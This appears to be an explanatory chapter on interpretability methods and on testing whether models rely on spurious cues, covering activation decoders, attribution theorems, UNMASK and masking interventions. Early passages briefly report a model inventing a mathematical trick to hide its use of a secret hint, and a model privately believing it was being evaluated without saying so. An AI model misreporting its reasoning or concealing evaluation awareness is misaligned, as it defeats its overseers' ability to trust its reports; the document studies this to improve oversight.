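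Their second case has better support. The model often wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and times and dates came up in about 30% of the decoder's answers about such questions. Concepts related to dates were among the most active more than 90% of the time. Earlier research had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, so an intervention also supports this explanation.

The decoder can be less accurate when it receives only a short list of concepts. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a homework question and a secret hint containing the answer. When asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to make up a mathematical trick. The decoder revealed the hint much more often, but it did so best when it received the full activity instead of the 16 concepts, so users could not trace its most accurate answers. More training data improved the decoder, but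 the concepts did not become much easier to interpret after about 100 million tokens.

A newer method uses text as the summary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction is less accurate. This gives a measure of quality without labels, but an accurate reconstruction does not prove that the description is true, because the two models could come to use a phrase in a sense that a reader wouldn't expect.

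Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods, such as other interpretability techniques and prompt changes.

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes building such checks into the tool. The assistant, which is still at the planning stage, would turn a user's question into a criterion that an experiment can test, then produce data that meet that criterion.

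### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed many of the methods for attribution graphs, has moved away from its original aim of fully explaining a network by breaking it into parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Another is that Claude and other systems have behaved in unwanted ways, and investigators need to know why. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

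Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. He therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

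## Checking that a discovered pattern drives the model

An analyst who sees a source tag highlighted in heatmaps of horse photographs could make three different claims: that photographs with the tag are more likely to have the label "horse", that explanations of the "horse" score highlight the tag, and that changing the tag changes the model's output. Only an experiment that changes the tag can show that the model relies on it.

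Each of these can be true without the others. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses "spurious correlation" for a pattern in the data and "shortcut" for one that a model actually uses. Waterbirds, for example, usually appear in front of water, but a bird classifier may or may not use the water. An explanation can also point to something the model ignores. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, for example, heatmaps of normal models often highlighted the hospital tag.

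A model can even rely on a cue that a heatmap cannot show. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to tell real photographs in product reviews from AI-generated ones. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.9999, where 1 is perfect, even on products it had never seen. But the real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. When the researchers re-encoded the generated test images as WebP, the score fell to 0.7254. The scores of five public detectors changed by at most 0.07, so re-encoding had not simply ruined the images. Compression leaves faint traces across the whole picture, so a heatmap has no particular region to highlight.

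### Why attributions cannot settle the question

Changing a feature with a high attribution may not change the model's output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large family of methods, using attributions to predict whether it will can be no better than guessing. The family includes every method that is both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

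Four invented models each have a single feature $x$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. With only one feature, completeness fixes the score at $f(2) - f(0)$.

| Model | Output for $x$ from 0 to 1 | Output for $x$ above 1 | Score | Effect of raising $x$ slightly from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0$ | $x - 1$ | 1 | Output rises |
| B | $2x$ | $3 - x$ | 1 | Output falls |
| C | $x$ | $1$ | 1 | No change |
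| D | $5 - 5x$ | $x - 1$ | −4 | Output rises |

Models A, B and C have the same score, but they respond to a change in $x$ in three different ways. Models A and D behave identically around $x = 2$ but have different scores because they differ near the baseline.

The theorem generalises this example. Suppose a user looks at a feature's score and decides whether the model has one kind of behaviour near the input or another, such as "no effect" or "some effect". Specificity is the probability of correctly answering "no effect", and sensitivity is the probability of correctly answering "some effect", each for the model on which the user does worst. For any complete and linear method,

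$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no way of reading the scores can guarantee a better result than that.

The proof needs two conditions. The baseline must include some values outside the range the user is asking about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the second condition. Someone could then change the model's behaviour far from the input to give the score any chosen value, without changing anything nearby, as in model D.

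This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used each method to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. However, the image tests treated single pixels as features, so they are weaker evidence about whether a heatmap highlights the right region.

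Users do draw the conclusions that the theorem undermines. One study of clinical trials, cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

Their remedy is to define the question precisely and then run the model on many altered inputs. Suppose the user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and the output never changes faster than $L$ per unit. A change of $\varepsilon$ can't appear and disappear instantly, so it must affect a whole stretch of values, and random trials will eventually land there. With $n$ trials, a simple test never reports an effect that doesn't exist, and it finds a real one with probability

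$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five trials give a probability of 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% requires about 20,000 trials. The user also needs a value for $L$, which is rarely available for a trained network.

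The theorems don't rule out several uses of attributions. For a linear model, the scores show how the output responds to each feature. A gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. Integrated gradients and SHAP still divide up the difference from the baseline, as they are defined to do. A score can also suggest which feature to test, even without a guarantee that the feature matters.

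According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), if two correlated features have equal effects in the data, then for any model that ranks one feature above the other, there is an equally accurate model with the opposite ranking. In simulations of this case, the ranking flipped nearly half the time. To make a claim about a training method rather than just one trained model, an analyst therefore has to retrain the model and test it again.

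### From a list of suspects to a tested cue

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole process from finding a pattern in text to testing whether a classifier relies on it. Its main example is MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A classifier must decide whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. These labels are called entailment, contradiction and neutral. Crowd workers wrote many of the hypotheses and often used negative words to create a contradiction, so a classifier can guess "contradiction" from the word "never" without comparing the sentences.

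GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, first reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as an executable rule, such as "the hypothesis contains a word from this list of negations", so a program can check every example the same way. On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 rules, and 172 remained after the system repaired faulty code and merged duplicates.

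The next step tests whether each rule goes with a label. With 172 rules and three labels there are 516 tests, so at the usual 5% threshold about 26 would succeed by chance even if no rule meant anything. UNMASK controls this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at rank $k$, for which

$$p_k \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

It accepts that result and all those before it. With $\alpha = 0.05$, false discoveries make up at most about 5% of the accepted results on average. On MNLI, a result needed a p-value below about 0.004 to be accepted.

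UNMASK runs these tests on 70% of the examples and repeats them on the other 30%. A rule must pass both times, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. The odds ratio is the odds of a label when the rule applies divided by the odds when it doesn't. The introduction to *UNMASK* gives an odds ratio of 2.86 for "never" and contradiction, but the detailed results give that figure for a rule covering 21 negative words, including "never". When that rule applies, 53% of the pairs are contradictions, compared with about 28% when it doesn't.

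All this concerns only the data. To test whether a classifier relies on a rule, GPT-4o rewrites an example so that the rule no longer applies but the correct label stays the same. In one example, the premise describes pagoda-style temples in Nepal, and the hypothesis is that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take this form because "no one knows" the style. GPT-4o changes the hypothesis to say that they "cannot" take this form because the style is "unknown". The new hypothesis still contradicts the premise but contains none of the listed negative words. A program checks that the rule no longer applies, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning.

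The researchers then measure the change in the probability that the classifier gives to the suspected label:

$$\Delta p = p(\text{label} \mid \text{edited}) - p(\text{label} \mid \text{original})$$

A rule counts as confirmed if the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. The researchers tested ten rules on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that they had trained on MNLI three times each.

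| Rule | Label | Odds ratio | Change for BERT (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| More than half the words in common | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both |
| High overall word overlap | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Both |
| Negative word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Both |
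| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| "There", "is" or similar in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Opposite absolute words, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
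| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The experiment confirmed nine of the ten rules for BERT and six for RoBERTa. An earlier screening step had checked whether each classifier predicted the suspected label more often when the rule applied but the label was wrong, and all ten rules passed for both models. The edits were therefore necessary, because even errors that fit a pattern did not reliably show that the pattern caused them.

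Ravuru and Srivastava take the failure of the last rule as evidence that a model does not necessarily use a strong association in the data. That is true in general, but this rule is a poor example. The test used only 27 examples and had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. The average fall of 7.4 points was larger than the falls for two rules that the experiment confirmed for BERT.

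The confirmed effects may also be overstated. A human reviewer found that 5 of 50 edited MNLI pairs had drifted in meaning, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". If the predicted probability fell from one to zero on each of those pairs, drift alone could lower the average by up to ten points. The cases were borderline, so the true contribution is probably much smaller. Drift also can't easily explain the rules confirmed only for BERT, because the same edits hardly changed RoBERTa's predictions. When an example contains more than one pattern, the edits remove several at once, as the Nepal edit did, so the measured change is an upper limit on any single pattern's contribution.

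The effects varied widely around these averages. For the rule about negative words, the published test statistics imply a standard deviation of roughly 28 points, more than three times the average fall, so removing these words must have mattered a great deal for some sentences and little or not at all for others.

The researchers also tried two sentiment datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, where BERT had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The statistical tests selected ten rules for each, such as the presence of "stupid" or "terrible". Five on SST-2 and eight on IMDB had enough examples for the editing test, which confirmed none of them. The average changes were only −0.26 and −0.67 points. BERT may still respond to words of praise and blame, because the edits had to keep the review's sentiment, so other words still conveyed it. The result shows that BERT did not depend on those particular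 words, and suggests that rewriting a text does not by itself lower the score, though only for one model and one training run.

In a dataset of online comments, by contrast, the test confirmed all ten rules for both models. Removing religious words lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 43 points, although the edits were meant to leave the comment as toxic as before. When the researchers removed one pattern at a time from BERT's inputs, all ten except the use of interjections still had an effect.

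UNMASK can find only patterns that fit in a short rule, so it misses cues such as topic or style. GPT-4o's training data may also have included published accounts of the biases in MNLI, so finding them again is less impressive than finding unknown ones. The two statistical steps can run without a classifier, as they did on a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, but in that case they show only which patterns correlate with the label in the data.

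### Editing images

For images, an analyst can choose among several kinds of edit.

| Edit | What it tests | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paste the cue into other images | Whether the cue is enough to change the output | The model may react to the edges of the patch |
| Crop out the cue or cover it with a colour | Whether the output depends on the cue in this image | The colour is new content, and cropping changes the composition |
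| Blur the cue | The same | The outline may still reveal what was there |
| Paint the cue out with an image generator | The same | The generator may redraw the cue |
| Process the whole file differently | Whether a property of the whole image matters | The processing may damage legitimate evidence |

Pasting in a cue and removing it can give different results. Pasting the tag onto a Ferrari changed the prediction to "horse", but removing it from a photograph of a horse may change nothing if the horse alone is enough for the label. An analyst who only removes cues could wrongly conclude that the model never uses them.

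A more serious problem is that models can respond strangely to unnatural edits. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Masking pushed the classifier's predictions towards "healthy" in general, so the change did not show that the masked parts were evidence for the tumour.

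This systematic shift is called missingness bias. To measure it, researchers compare how often the model predicts each class on masked images, $q_c$, with how often it does so on complete ones, $p_c$:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a model predicts "healthy" for half of the complete scans and 90% of the masked ones, the bias is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. The bias is zero if masking leaves the proportions unchanged.

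Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias with a small linear layer that adjusts the model's outputs. They train it so that a masked image gets the label the original model gave the complete one. On a set of chest X-rays, this reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009, compared with 0.027 for retraining the whole model and 0.097 for filling the gaps with the average pixel value. But the correction can distort a test of a cue, because the adjusted model is no longer quite the model under study and has been trained to keep the same label even when the mask covers evidence that mattered.

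No filler used to replace masked input is neutral. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, replaced entire sound clips with zeros, noise or time-averaged versions of themselves, and gave the results to three audio classifiers. Two classifiers most often labelled the zeros "silence", and the third labelled them "music". The classifiers labelled the noise "white noise" or "static", and gave the averages labels such as "mains hum". A partly masked clip is therefore a mixture of the original and another recognisable sound.

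Painting out a cue realistically avoids some of these problems, but in *Inpainting Insights* (2026) an image generator meant to remove three rose hips redrew them from traces left at the edge of the mask. Widening the mask by a few pixels hid the traces. The size of the masked area can also affect the result in other ways. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing the size of a grey square moved the focus of the heatmap.

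It helps to compare the edit with control edits that are just as unnatural. Kuturin and colleagues did this when they tested heatmaps of their repaired detector. They blurred the regions that each heatmap ranked highest, measured how far the score fell, and repeated the test with randomly chosen regions. Of 17 sets of maps, 12 did better than random on photographs with a small AI-made edit, and 8 did so on fully generated images. One of the 17 marked the centre of every picture, and on generated images, blurring the centre had less effect than blurring random regions.

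The same heatmap methods had shown no advantage over random maps on an earlier version of the detector, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real. A score close to its minimum has little room to fall, so a failed test may reflect the model's output rather than the explanation. On that version, replacing the blur with an average colour turned one family of methods' advantage into a disadvantage. The researchers did not repeat this comparison on the repaired detector, so the results for the repaired detector hold only for blurring.

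### Changing internal units

Analysts can also intervene inside a network by amplifying units, replacing their activity with activity from another input, or switching them off, as Arora and colleagues did with groups of neurons in ADAG. Switching a unit off usually means setting it to zero, which can be unnatural if the unit is never at zero on real inputs. Later parts of the network can also compensate for a missing unit, so a small effect doesn't prove the unit was irrelevant.

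The opposite mistake is to get the expected answer for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention produce activity unlike anything the network has on real inputs. This can be harmless, but it can also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. Suppose a neuron's output is $\max(0,\, u - 4)$ and $u$ never exceeds 3 on real inputs, so the output is always 0. If an analyst raises $u$ from 2 to 6, the output becomes 2, which may push the model towards the answer the analyst expected.

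In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how easily this happens by planting such silent pathways in four language models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In one task, the model continued "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", and the interventions were meant to change the pronoun by altering the model's activity. They could then switch off the planted pathways to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

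A common safeguard is to check that the altered activity is close to natural activity. On the pronoun task, the usual distance measures did worse than chance at identifying successes that depended on planted pathways, because those interventions tended to be closer to natural activity than the genuine ones. Methods that search for the most effective intervention were especially vulnerable. When one of them searched a model with easily detectable planted pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on this task got more than half their effect from those pathways. In GPT-2, the smallest of the four models, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%.

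Liu and Chen's own check is to force later neurons to stay within the range they have on real inputs with the same answer, and measure how much of the intervention's effect disappears. This worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range, but was unreliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

In GPT-2 and two Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The true share of misleading successes could be higher, because the check misses unusual combinations of neuron values that are each within range. In the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes in one grammar experiment failed the check, but the researchers had deliberately kept the search from using the direction that seemed genuine. Ordinary interventions therefore seem less likely to mislead than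 optimised ones, at least in these models and tasks.

### A short protocol

The source tag can serve as an example of how to plan a test.

1. **Write down the claim before testing it.** It should name the model, the inputs it covers and the smallest effect that would count, such as "adding the tag to photographs without horses changes the prediction to 'horse' in at least half of them". The inputs should match those the model will meet in use. Kuturin and colleagues first repaired their detector by re-encoding only the generated training images. It then scored 0.9976 on re-encoded test images but caught only 24.7% of generated images in their original format. Encoding both classes in the same way worked much better.
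2. **Use fresh inputs.** Photographs that suggested the pattern will tend to confirm it. An analyst who tests many patterns should correct for the number of tests and repeat the successful ones on another set of photographs.
3. **Make the change in more than one way.** The analyst can paste the tag into some photographs and remove it from others, using at least two kinds of filler. If the results disagree, the edit itself may be responsible.
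4. **Include a control cue.** This could be unrelated text of the same size, in the same corner and with the same kind of edges. For removals, the control is to cover an equally large area elsewhere.
5. **Report how often the effect occurs, as well as its average size.** An average fall of eight points could mean that every score fell by eight, or that 8% of the scores fell by 100 and the rest stayed the same. If the tag changes the prediction to "horse" in 140 of 200 photographs and the control text does so in 12, the analyst should give both numbers, along with any photographs where the edit failed.
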